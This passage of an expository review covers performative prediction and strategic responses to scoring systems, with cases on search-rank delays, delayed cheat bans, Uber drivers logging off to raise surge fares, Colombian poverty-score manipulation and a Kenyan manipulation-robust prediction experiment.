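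The penalty changes where the model ends up. With a = 10 and b = −1.5, a penalty of 1 makes retraining converge to about 2.9 points, whereas half steps would converge to the fixed point of 4. With b = 1.2, the same penalty makes it converge to 12.5, while the fixed point without a penalty is −50, which has the wrong sign and would reverse the ranking of applicants. Hardt's guarantee is that the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal. That is enough for a platform that only has to rank videos correctly, but a lender that sets interest rates also needs predictions of the right size.

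In this model, the decision-maker can work out b after just two retrainings. The bank that went from 5 to 2.5 to 6.25 made changes of −2.5 and 3.75, and their ratio, −1.5, gives b. The bank can then calculate that a is 10 and go straight to 4. Hardt warns that this calculation fails without further assumptions if the environment also changes between retrainings, as it usually does for a lender.

If only the ranking matters, the decision-maker can rescale its model to the same overall size after every retraining. The model then converges to the direction of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, although stronger feedback slows convergence. In Hardt's example of a platform, display ranking accounts for 90 per cent of a click and quality for 10 per cent. By the formula in the proof, the remaining misalignment shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so the platform would need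 up to about 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of it. Retraining more often speeds this up, provided that viewers react within each round.

These results require the best new prediction to be a straight-line function of the deployed one, though people's underlying responses need not be. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that, without such structure, finding an approximately stable model just past the 2020 threshold is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. It remains this hard even with simple losses and straight-line reactions if the parameters have to stay within limits, which Hardt's models do not require. The paper also warns that extra regularisation may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

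### A stable model can be the worst one

A bank's model can converge, meaning that it stops changing, without being good. To measure quality, Perdomo and colleagues use performative risk, a model's average loss on the data it produces. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. In strategic classification, a Stackelberg leader would choose this optimal model, while a stable model is only the best response to the current data.

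*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges smoothly to the model with the highest performative risk. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data point z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. The best fit to the current data is θ = z, so every retraining multiplies θ by 0.75.

| Retrainings | θ | Performative risk |
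|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| Many | 0 | 0 |

Each new model beats the old one on the data available at the time but does worse once the data change in response. A bank would do best never to retrain, and the more often it retrains, the sooner it reaches the worst model. The 2020 condition holds throughout (ε = 0.75 and γ = β = 1), and the model never overshoots.

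This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues proved that below that range, and under a further assumption about how the data shift, performative risk is convex, so a decision-maker can search for the optimal model directly. They recommend first estimating how the population reacts to different models and then choosing the best one given those reactions. To do so, a bank has to deploy models it doesn't expect to keep, which it never does deliberately in ordinary retraining.

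Low performative risk can be a poor goal for everyone except the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias grows with the strength of the prediction. The optimal prediction is stronger than the stable one because a strong prediction pushes the outcome closer to certainty, making it easier to predict. A lender that minimised its prediction error in this way might charge risky borrowers so much that they reliably defaulted.

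### Learning only from accepted applicants

A real lender's data also don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a gap researchers call selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this gap can distort retraining even if applicants do not react.

In one example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature value of −1 and the rest have +1, and the model can't give the feature a negative weight. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But a bank that starts with any positive weight accepts only applicants with +1, and they all repay. The bank concludes that +1 predicts repayment and raises the weight as far as the model allows. Further retraining keeps the weight there, because the bank never lends to applicants with −1 and so never learns that they would repay too.

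One remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume close to the worst about the model's predictions for them. For each of these applicants, the bank estimates the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, then trains the model against the less favourable possibility. It can narrow the range by assuming that similar people have similar chances of repayment, and by using data on everyone it has ever accepted. This method keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that would be stable with complete data, but does not guarantee convergence.

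Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated loan market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 observations per round and 400 rounds of retraining. An applicant's credit score rose or fell after each round, depending on the bank's prediction and her real chance of repaying. The plausible range for rejected applicants soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points, and ended at about 8. The robust method finished at a distance of 0.212 from the stable model, closer than any other method without access to the missing outcomes. Reusing data from earlier models performed almost exactly like training on accepted applicants alone.

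The narrow range depends on knowing how quickly repayment chances can change between similar applicants. The bank can't learn this from accepted applicants, although the researchers also tried estimating it from a small group accepted at random. In their main experiment, they assumed the correct value. Setting it 50 per cent too high raised the final distance to 0.282. Setting it 50 per cent too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the method's guarantee may then no longer hold. Retraining more often cannot supply the missing information, because it concerns people the bank rejects, but making a few loans to applicants below the threshold could.

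### When people leave

Retraining can also change who is in the population. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study services whose users benefit from accurate predictions, such as recommendations or medical advice. Groups that get accurate predictions grow, because satisfied users stay and invite friends, while groups that get poor ones shrink. This account fits loan applicants less well, since they want to be accepted whether or not the prediction is right.

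If the service trains its model once and never updates it, the group it predicts most accurately at the start eventually replaces all the others. Saig and Rosenfeld proved that retraining usually doesn't prevent one group from taking over if each new model is the most accurate one possible for the current users. A larger group has more influence on the model, so the model serves that group better and the group grows further. Several groups may coexist at an unstable fixed point, but in every stable state only one group remains.

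The service may not notice anything wrong, because its overall accuracy ends up at least as high as it started. Some of any gain may come from losing the users who were hard to predict. The theory describes only the final state, not how long the losing groups take to disappear, and it omits outside forces that might keep them in place.

Saig and Rosenfeld illustrated the problem with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. One group of simulated users had the original images and the other had mirror images. A neural network trained on an equal mixture was 93.5 per cent accurate, because each group's images helped it to learn the other's. Retraining nevertheless led to a state in which only one group remained and accuracy was 92.6 per cent.

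Both groups can remain when the model learns imperfectly. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, one group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and a fifth of the labels for each group's most common digits were wrong. The network memorised nearly all its training data, including the errors. As a group grew, it therefore added more wrong labels for its own digits to the training set, which made the network's predictions for that group worse and stopped its growth. The two groups coexisted stably at 80.4 per cent accuracy, where the wrong labels limited the maximum possible accuracy to 84 per cent.

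A service can also keep both groups deliberately, by retraining as if the population had moved in the opposite direction. If the target is an equal split and one group has grown to 60 per cent, the service weights its data as though that group made up 40 per cent. The model then favours the smaller group until the balance returns. In the simulation with mirror images, this made the unstable mixture stable and preserved its higher accuracy.

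## Search rankings, cheating bans and ride fares: fast and delayed responses in practice

A company can learn quickly and still respond slowly. It may know today that a web page is using tricks to rank higher or that a player is cheating, but wait weeks before responding. According to the theory of deliberate delay, a company should wait when patient people could otherwise mislead a fast learner. Google has patented one form of delay and some game publishers use another, both to stop manipulators from learning by trial and error. Ride-hailing fares, by contrast, respond to a shortage of drivers within minutes, and drivers have used this to raise fares.

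### A search rank that moves slowly or the wrong way

Some website owners try to rank higher in search results by repeating keywords, hiding text in the background colour or setting up pages that exist only to link to other pages. If the search engine publishes a new rank as soon as it computes one, the owner learns at once whether a trick worked, and can keep it or try another.

Google obtained two patents, in 2012 and 2014, on a method for spoiling this feedback, both going back to a June 2005 application. The 2012 patent, *Ranking documents*, claims the use of a "rank transition function", a rule that moves a page from its old rank to its new one over a period. The search engine computes the new rank immediately, but until the period ends, the published rank changes in a way that the page's owner cannot predict.

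In the patents' example, a page has a rank of 0.60, where higher is better, and its owner's tricks would raise it to 0.66. One of the functions makes the published rank move like a weight on a damped spring. A standard equation for such a movement is

P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′

where P is the published rank, R is the rank the search engine has computed, and k₁ and k₂ set the speed and the damping. The patents show a rank that takes about 70 days to settle. If the damping is just strong enough to prevent overshooting, the page would be at about 0.61 after one week, 0.62 after two and 0.65 after a month.

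Another function first moves the rank in the wrong direction, so the page drops for about 20 days and reaches 0.66 only after about 70 days. The search engine can also choose between functions at random, add noise, or apply larger swings to pages it has already identified as suspicious.

The method is meant to expose manipulators as well as confuse them. An owner who sees no improvement may add more keywords or links, and one who sees the page drop may undo earlier edits, especially if a paying client complains. The search engine compares the timing of these edits with the ranks it published. If the edits keep following its artificial rank changes, it treats this as evidence of manipulation and lowers the page's rank if the evidence is strong enough.

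Haghtalab and colleagues' delay works even when people know about it, but much of this method's effect depends on surprise. An owner who knew that every change took 70 days could make one change, wait and see the result, but she could run only about five tests a year on a page.

Honest owners would bear some of the harm. The patents acknowledge that legitimate changes also alter a page's rank, and the search engine can't at first distinguish them from spam. A shopkeeper who improves her page would have to wait for the benefit. If she saw the page drop and restored the old version, she would be doing what the patents expect of a spammer. People searching in the meantime would get results in an order that is out of date by the search engine's own calculations.

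This method lengthens only the delay between observing and acting, since the search engine still evaluates pages as quickly as before. Google would gain if manipulators learned less from each attempt, but the patents include no experiment comparing delayed ranks with immediate ones. They also don't show that Google ever used the method, and companies patent many inventions they never use.

### Bans that come later

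The game publisher Riot Games does say that it delays its response. Its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, protects the online shooter VALORANT, where Riot banned more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating in four years. Chavez, writing for the Vanguard team in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, explains that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account. If Riot banned the account immediately, the developer of the cheating software would learn that Riot could detect the current version, and could then change and retest it until no ban followed. According to Chavez, the delay slows this process and keeps Riot's detection methods useful for longer.

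His colleague mirageofpenguins, in *Vanguard x LoL*, gives the same reason for delayed bans in League of Legends, another Riot game. Riot blocks cheating where it can, but if blocking would reveal too much about how it detects a cheat, it records the cheating and acts later. Before Vanguard, the team hid traps in the game, but each worked only once because the bans that followed drew so much attention that cheaters soon found the trap.

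Until the ban, honest players keep losing to someone Riot already knows is cheating. In League of Legends, players who used automation well won about 80 per cent of their ranked games. Chavez admits that the delay harms some players, and he announced a plan to refund their lost ranking points. The refunds began in March 2025 (Arévalo-Östberg, 2025, *VALORANT Patch 10.05 Notes*). According to Hotspawn's *Ranked Rollbacks drop with VALORANT Patch 10.05*, they cover losses from the previous week, up to a limit for each competitive season. They therefore compensate players better for short delays than for long ones.

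An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worth this drawback. Suppose a detection method catches 100 new accounts a day, and a cheat developer must lose five test accounts, one after another, to learn how to avoid it. If bans come after a day, the method works for five days and catches 500 accounts. If they come after two weeks, it works for 70 days and catches 7,000, but each of those accounts cheats for 14 days before the ban.

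| Over 70 days | Ban after one day | Ban after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts caught | 500 | 7,000 |
| Accounts missed | 6,500 | 0 |
| Days of cheating by caught accounts | 500 | 98,000 |

The delay reduces cheating overall only if each of the 6,500 missed accounts would have cheated for more than 15 days. That depends on how quickly Riot could have replaced the broken detection method. The example also works only if banned cheaters stay away. When mirageofpenguins wrote, a replacement League of Legends account cost about two dollars. Under a long delay, a cheater who bought one right after each ban would play almost without interruption.

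Riot has published charts of how many matches cheaters play before a ban and how many games include a cheater, but it has not published a comparison of different delays. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, Koskinas reported that VALORANT had more cheaters during a few weeks when Riot's holiday break stopped all software updates, and that their number was falling rapidly again. This suggests that slow updates help cheaters, although there was no comparison group and cheaters may also have more time to play during the holidays. The break stopped updates but did not change how long Riot waited to ban cheaters it had detected. A publisher may do best by updating its detection quickly but waiting to ban the cheaters it detects.

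Other publishers prefer to act at once. PUBG's *Strengthening Anti-Cheat Measures and Future Plans* describes a system that detects suspicious accounts in real time and blocks them immediately, so that players are less likely to meet a cheater. The publisher warns that its stricter standards may lead to more bans of innocent players. Counter-Strike 2 automatically cancels a match when its live system detects a cheater, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. Acting immediately protects current players but lets cheat developers learn sooner that a cheat has been detected. Neither publisher has released evidence on whether its games end up with fewer cheaters this way.

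Publishers may also ban accounts in batches for publicity. Vice's *Warzone Just Banned Over 50,000 Cheaters* reports at least 265,000 bans in a Call of Duty game, announced in waves of 15,000 to 70,000 accounts. According to Vice, the latest wave was probably an attempt to restore confidence in the game's anti-cheat system. So a ban wave alone does not show that a publisher is protecting its detection methods.

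### Drivers who log off until the fare rises

An Uber fare consists of a base price, which depends on the length of the trip, and a surge fee, which rises when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. The higher fare is supposed to discourage some passengers and attract more drivers. But the algorithm counts only drivers who are online, so drivers can create a shortage by switching off their apps.

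*Uber Surge Club*, an online collection of reports about this practice, describes how it worked in 2019 at Reagan National Airport in Washington. Drivers waiting in the car park knew when planes would land. About five minutes before a landing, a few organisers gave a signal and the drivers all switched off their apps. They watched on another app as the surge fee rose to $10 or $12, and sometimes to $19, then went back online together and collected the higher fare.

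At Boston's airport in 2016, drivers kept the shortage going for longer. They planned to hold fares at 1.5 times normal for 12 hours, and hired someone to make sure only two drivers were online at any time. After a few hours, the surge stopped growing. The drivers noticed cars on the passenger app they could not account for, and suspected that Uber had added fake ones to break the strike. Uber then emailed them, threatening to deactivate their accounts, and the drivers instead sent a delegation to its office with a list of complaints.

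It is hard to tell how common such log-offs are. The University of Warwick reported in 2017 that Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson had interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the fare surged, and said this happened every week. But forum posts can't show how many drivers took part. Uber said in 2019 that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, called such behaviour fraudulent and said it could lead to deactivation.

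Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, looked for signs in Uber fares that drivers were logging off. They collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas over less than four weeks in 2019. At Reagan National, the evening fare jumped repeatedly, with no apparent connection to the number of seats on arriving planes. They found similar patterns at six other locations, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chennai. They do not claim that drivers caused all of these surges, since they could not see who was online. The lack of connection with arrivals is also a little puzzling if drivers timed their log-offs to landings, as drivers said they did.

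### Why drivers need each other, and why speed matters

Schröder and colleagues explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. Suppose there are 1.5 customers on average, the base fare is $10 and the surge fee can reach $12. If one driver logs off, their formula puts the fare at $14. If both do, it rises to $22. Drivers who log off come back online in time to collect the higher fare, but a driver who never left gets the first customer.

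| Expected earnings | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay online** | $7.50 | $14.00 |
| **Log off** | $7.00 | $16.50 |

A driver gains by logging off only if the other driver does too. This is why the drivers signalled in the car park, where everybody could see whether the others were taking part. Logging off would pay regardless of what the other driver did if there were two customers for the two drivers, and would never pay if there were 1.5 customers and the maximum surge fee were below $6.

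Schröder and colleagues argue that capping the surge fee is not an effective remedy. If passengers are very sensitive to price, a high surge drives them away, which makes logging off risky for drivers, while a small surge lets drivers gain without losing many customers. Uber capped the fee at Reagan National after the first reports. The repeated surges in the data all have the same height, which Schröder and colleagues attribute to the cap, so the cap seems to have limited the surges without ending them.

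Speed here means how soon the fare reacts to the number of drivers online. Drivers at Reagan National benefited from a fare that rose quickly. If the fare had responded to the average number of drivers over the previous hour, a five-minute log-off by everyone would have lowered that average by only a twelfth. But passengers would also have waited longer for extra drivers during a real shortage.

However, the drivers in the two-driver game also need the fare to fall slowly, because they profit by accepting customers before the algorithm responds to their return. If the fare fell as soon as they returned, they would lose this profit, so a platform might defend itself against brief log-offs by reacting faster. This would not have helped against the Boston drivers, who kept most of their group offline the whole time. None of the research described here measures what happens when a platform changes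 how quickly its fares react.

### Formulas and lockouts

Platforms can also change how they pay drivers. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) compare two ways of calculating surge pay. A multiplicative surge raises the whole fare by a percentage, while an additive surge adds about the same number of dollars to every trip. Their work informed a new pay formula at Uber, where Nazerzadeh also worked.

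Suppose a driver normally earns $1 a minute, and a surge is about to end. She can take a 40-minute trip, or a 10-minute trip followed by 30 minutes of work at the normal rate. Ignoring the time between trips, she earns

| | 10-minute trip, then normal work | 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Surge of 1.6 times the fare | $46.00 | $64.00 |
| Surge of $7.80 per trip | $47.80 | $47.80 |

With multiplicative surge, a driver has a reason to refuse a short trip and wait for a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that this can happen whenever surges come and go, even if she knows and accepts all the rules. They derived a payment formula under which accepting every trip is best for her, and found that additive surge comes close to it. In data from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas, additive surge also reflected the value of trips more accurately than multiplicative surge did.

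This formula removes the incentive to reject trips during a surge, but not the incentive to create one. Garg and Nazerzadeh model a single driver who cannot influence when surges happen. Under an additive formula, drivers see surges in dollars. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges that way, so they were probably already working under such a formula when they logged off.

Tripathy's *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies* models drivers who coordinate to raise fares. The platform switches to a higher surge fare when demand is high enough relative to the number of drivers online. Drivers can agree to have fewer of them appear online, take turns serving customers and share the earnings. They do best by hiding just enough drivers to trigger the surge fare, because hiding more would lose customers without raising the fare further.

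The platform may gain too, because it keeps part of each fare. Tripathy found that drivers collude when passengers are moderately sensitive to waiting, and that in some of these cases the platform gains more from the higher fare than it loses from fewer trips. This might explain why platforms have not tried harder to stop the practice, but the model isn't fitted to data, and the example Tripathy plots has a surge fare about seven times the base fare. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) has the platform set fares in anticipation of drivers who hide, which makes it the leader in the order of play.

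For cases where log-offs harm the platform, Tripathy considers a bonus for drivers who stay online after a trip. A large enough bonus removes the reason to log off, but it may cost the platform more than it saves. The alternative is a freeze period, during which a driver who has logged off can't return. In the model, a long enough freeze stops the log-offs at no direct cost to the platform. The freeze slows drivers' responses without slowing fare changes, so the platform can still respond quickly to real shortages.

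Both remedies also make drivers lose more when they take ordinary breaks, and Tripathy warns that a long freeze could disrupt their normal routines. Bonuses already have this effect. *Beyond Riding* (2025) quotes a driver who says that he can miss a ride that counts towards a bonus by spending a few seconds in the bathroom.

### Organised drivers in 2025 and 2026

The most recent log-offs described in *Uber Surge Club* are from 2019, and its author could not tell whether the method still worked. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little evidence on log-offs but describes other ways drivers organise. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool that collects fare data from many drivers for labour organisers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, lists similar projects, including tools that workers use to monitor the algorithms that manage them. Sharing data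 may help drivers notice a rule change sooner than any of them could alone, which would help the population adapt faster relative to the platform.

Organising remains difficult. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines mathematically how much a group can achieve against an algorithm when its members coordinate imperfectly or several groups act at once. It also mentions practical obstacles such as teaching people exactly what to do and coordinating across different devices. Drivers also risk their income. In *Beyond Riding*, one driver describes a platform's warnings against using the "last ride" setting too freely, a practice that would make the supply of drivers less predictable. Another says that after such a warning, people supporting a family will not risk their only source of income.

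A European Union directive may soon make the rules easier to learn. By December 2026, member states must require platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions and how workers' own behaviour affects them. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated what might follow if drivers gave this information to an AI assistant. They compared a reactive policy, which sends idle drivers to places where the platform has just lost customers, with an anticipatory policy, which sends them where the platform expects demand.

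In a simulation of Manhattan with 500 drivers, each run by a language model that tried to maximise the driver's income, disclosure cut the share of the platform's suggestions that drivers declined from about 80 to 25 per cent under both policies. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7 per cent of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the anticipatory one. When only some drivers used an AI assistant, those drivers mostly took fares from the others under the reactive policy, but under the anticipatory policy they served passengers whom the platform would otherwise have lost.

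This is the closest these studies come to testing a quick reaction against an alternative, but the two policies update equally often and differ in the information they use. The simulated drivers also had no memory and did not coordinate, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would lead to more log-offs. Wang and Fielbaum cite earlier models of log-offs in which drivers know the pricing rule, including one by Yu and colleagues in which a minimum price stops the resulting cycles.

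## A Colombian poverty score and a Kenyan phone experiment: how people respond to being scored

Drivers who log off until the fare rises know the rule they are exploiting. Most people scored by an algorithm know much less about its rule, yet nearly all the models assume that they adapt. Field studies from Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, and research on bank lending, show that they do, sometimes within days. But how much they adapt depends heavily on what they know about the rule, and often someone other than the person being scored changes the data.

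### A cutoff at 47 points

Governments of poorer countries often can't check incomes, because most households pay no income tax. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) explain in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* that many governments instead send interviewers door to door to record possessions and housing, then predict each household's income from the answers.

Colombia used a system of this kind, known as SISBEN, from 1994. A computer program used the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, people with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance.

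In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. They found no clear break in the distribution of scores at the cutoff of 47 in the first few years. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, a sharp drop appeared in the number of people scoring just above the cutoff, and it grew over the following years.

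Honest answers should not produce such a drop, because a family at 48 is hardly richer than one at 47. Camacho and Conover checked that the formula doesn't create one by counting how many of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. They also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect benefits. They again found no break at 47, so a recession in 1999 can't explain the pattern.

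They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget.

### Officials who changed the answers

Some families may have lied to the interviewers, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their assets or borrowing children. But much of their evidence points to officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person handled all the records.

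Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in groups of families with suspiciously similar answers. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below the cutoff, compared with half of those in the 1993 household survey. Interviews after 1997 accounted for 91 per cent of them. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program compute a lower score.

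Their explanation is that local politicians were buying votes. The drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. The drop was slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers, who might have noticed the cheating.

Politicians were using the system before they knew the formula. Many people at first thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around the elections of the mid-1990s. People later learned that they also needed a low score, so the change in 1998 may reflect what both voters and officials had learned. Municipalities processed the interviews themselves from the start, and officials could perhaps have found low-scoring answers by trial and error, but the drop at 47 appeared only after they received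 the formula.

### A slow redesign

The government began a second round of interviews in 2003, about six years after officials had learned the old formula. It used a new questionnaire and a new formula that it kept secret. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities.

In the lending model, slow banks can gain because Good applicants adapt to a strict threshold. The Colombian government gained nothing similar by leaving its formula in place, because nobody helped it by getting a score below 47. It was more like an email provider that leaves the same spam filter running for years.

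Changing the formula more often might not have stopped the cheating, because the same officials could have learned each new version if the government had given it to them. Regular comparisons with household surveys, like those Camacho and Conover made later, could have exposed the cheating without any change to the formula.

The redesign changed the questions, the formula, its secrecy and the timing of interviews all at once, so even a clear improvement would not show which change had worked. Secrecy also did not end manipulation. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the new system.

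### Loan officers who try again

Some bank employees also gain when an application passes. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. Loan officers whose pay depended on how much they lent manipulated the ratings significantly, even though the ratings used only hard information, meaning facts and figures rather than the officer's impression of the borrower.

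An earlier working paper by Berg, Puri and Rocholl describes how the officers did it. If an application fell short of the cutoff, an officer could enter it again with different information until it passed. Officers made more attempts when an application would otherwise have failed, and this pattern moved with the cutoff when it changed. Applications with more attempts were also more likely to end in default, so the officers were not just correcting typing errors.

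Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a controlled experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Loan originations rose by 31 per cent and the default rate by 28 per cent. These results show how strongly the officers responded to their pay, but not that they falsified anything.

The lending model has no such insiders. An applicant trying to work out a bank's threshold may learn only whether the bank accepted or refused each application, whereas an officer who can re-enter the data gets several tries at the same application. A bank that raises its threshold more often may therefore gain little if its own staff can find the new one immediately. It could instead limit the number of attempts, treat repeated attempts as a warning sign or change how it pays its officers, none of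 which requires faster retraining.

### Televisions missing from a survey

Indonesia conducts a census of poor households every three to four years and keeps its scoring formula secret. In 2015, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to add questions to a census of 25 million households. They randomly assigned each province a question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms. They also chose at random between a question about active SIM cards and one about modern toilets.

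Households had reason to expect the same questions next time, since 26 of the 29 questions about assets in the 2011 census appeared again in 2015. If they understood the system and responded fully to it, it would work like a tax of about 15 per cent on their consumption.

About six months later, in a separate national survey, households in provinces with the television question were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. But retailers' sales data showed no fall in purchases. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 per cent of the difference came from what people reported rather than what they owned. By the following year, the difference had disappeared. They found no effect on SIM cards in the survey or in phone companies' records, although that estimate was less precise.

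People had therefore hidden televisions from a survey that could not affect their benefits, probably because they wrongly thought it could. This suggests that the census question made them cautious but they didn't know how the system worked. The experiment can't show how many people lied in the census itself, because there are no answers to compare from the provinces where the census didn't ask about televisions.

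The result is reassuring because few people seem to have actually gone without a television to look poorer. A simpler and more visible rule can change behaviour more. Banerjee and colleagues note that when England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, owners boarded windows up.

### Measuring what it costs to game a score

The studies from Colombia and Indonesia show that people responded to being scored, but not how much effort this took. To measure that effort, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built their own scoring system in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including when they made calls and sent texts. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide whom to lend to. At the time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding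 digital loan.

Each Wednesday, participants could see that week's offer. In some weeks they received the same payment whatever they did. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the two kinds of week showed how easily people could change each behaviour.

Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by m units costs a person ½cm². Someone who earns β cents per unit then does best by changing it by

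m = β / c

A small c means the behaviour is easy to game. The table gives their estimates of c for a participant without advanced technical skills, and the weekly change the formula implies for a reward of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | c | Extra units per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
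| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |

If paid one cent per text, this participant would send 29 more texts, earning 29 cents for effort and expense worth about 14 cents. Someone with advanced skills would find manipulation about 9 per cent easier. Ease varied more for other reasons, with people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

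These costs reflect what people could do within a week, and people might find easier methods if a rule stayed in place longer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), describes how the team tried to allow for this. They held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, then discussed such methods with participants when they joined.

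### A rule that expects manipulation

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. The payment came from one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that behaviour would stay as it was in the unpaid weeks. The robust rule used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to the rule itself. It chose the weights β and the constant α that minimise the average of

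[y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]²

where y is the payment the person ought to get, x is the person's usual behaviour and C contains the costs of changing each behaviour. The term C⁻¹β is the change that the weights will provoke, and the standard rule leaves it out.

If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the constant would cancel the change, as it would in Zrnic and colleagues' regression example. The damage comes from differences between people, because the rule scores someone who sends few texts by habit the same as someone who has cut back to get a higher payment.

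High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard rule therefore paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Because people can easily change how many texts they send, the robust rule cut that deduction to 0.107 cents, but it still paid 0.542 cents for a call. It also dropped the standard rule's small reward for texts received and added a deduction for evening texts, which are a little harder to change.

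Björkegren and colleagues gave some participants the exact formula and a calculator to try it out, and told others only what kind of person the app was designed to identify. The table shows the typical error in payments (root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics they tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
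| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's prediction if participants knew the formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Revealing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. The robust rule's error with its formula revealed was only 9.3 per cent higher than the standard rule's error with its formula hidden. For the income rule alone, the robust rule's advantage ($3.48 against $3.68) was within the margin of error.

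Both rules predicted poorly to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Participants harmed the standard rule's accuracy much less than the model had predicted, so estimates based on the measured costs may overstate how well people game a rule with several features. The experiment still gives good evidence that a decision-maker can reduce the harm from gaming by planning for it.

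Among participants who knew the formula, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 per cent among those who didn't. However, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Planning ahead or retraining

A decision-maker that uses the robust rule acts as a Stackelberg leader. Björkegren and colleagues compared this approach with retraining, but only in simulations, using numbers they chose to make manipulation very harmful.

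In the 2025 simulation, each retraining used only data from the previous round, and the rule never settled. It alternated between relying heavily on an easily gamed feature and nearly ignoring it, like the bank that overshoots when it closes the whole gap at every step. After 1,000 retrainings, its squared error was still above 1,000 in every round, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

The 2020 version includes a different simulation, in which each retraining uses the data from all earlier rounds. This works like taking smaller and smaller steps, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data.

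| Retrainings | Squared error if the first rule is standard | Squared error if the first rule is robust but uses wrong costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,961 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 626 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.1 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | not reported |

Given the correct costs, the robust rule had an error of 1.94 without any retraining. Björkegren and colleagues stress that retraining took more than 1,000 rounds to get close to this, which would be 19 years at one round a week. But most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. A lender that could survive those rounds would soon have a usable rule, and one that started with even a rough estimate of the costs would avoid the worst rounds.

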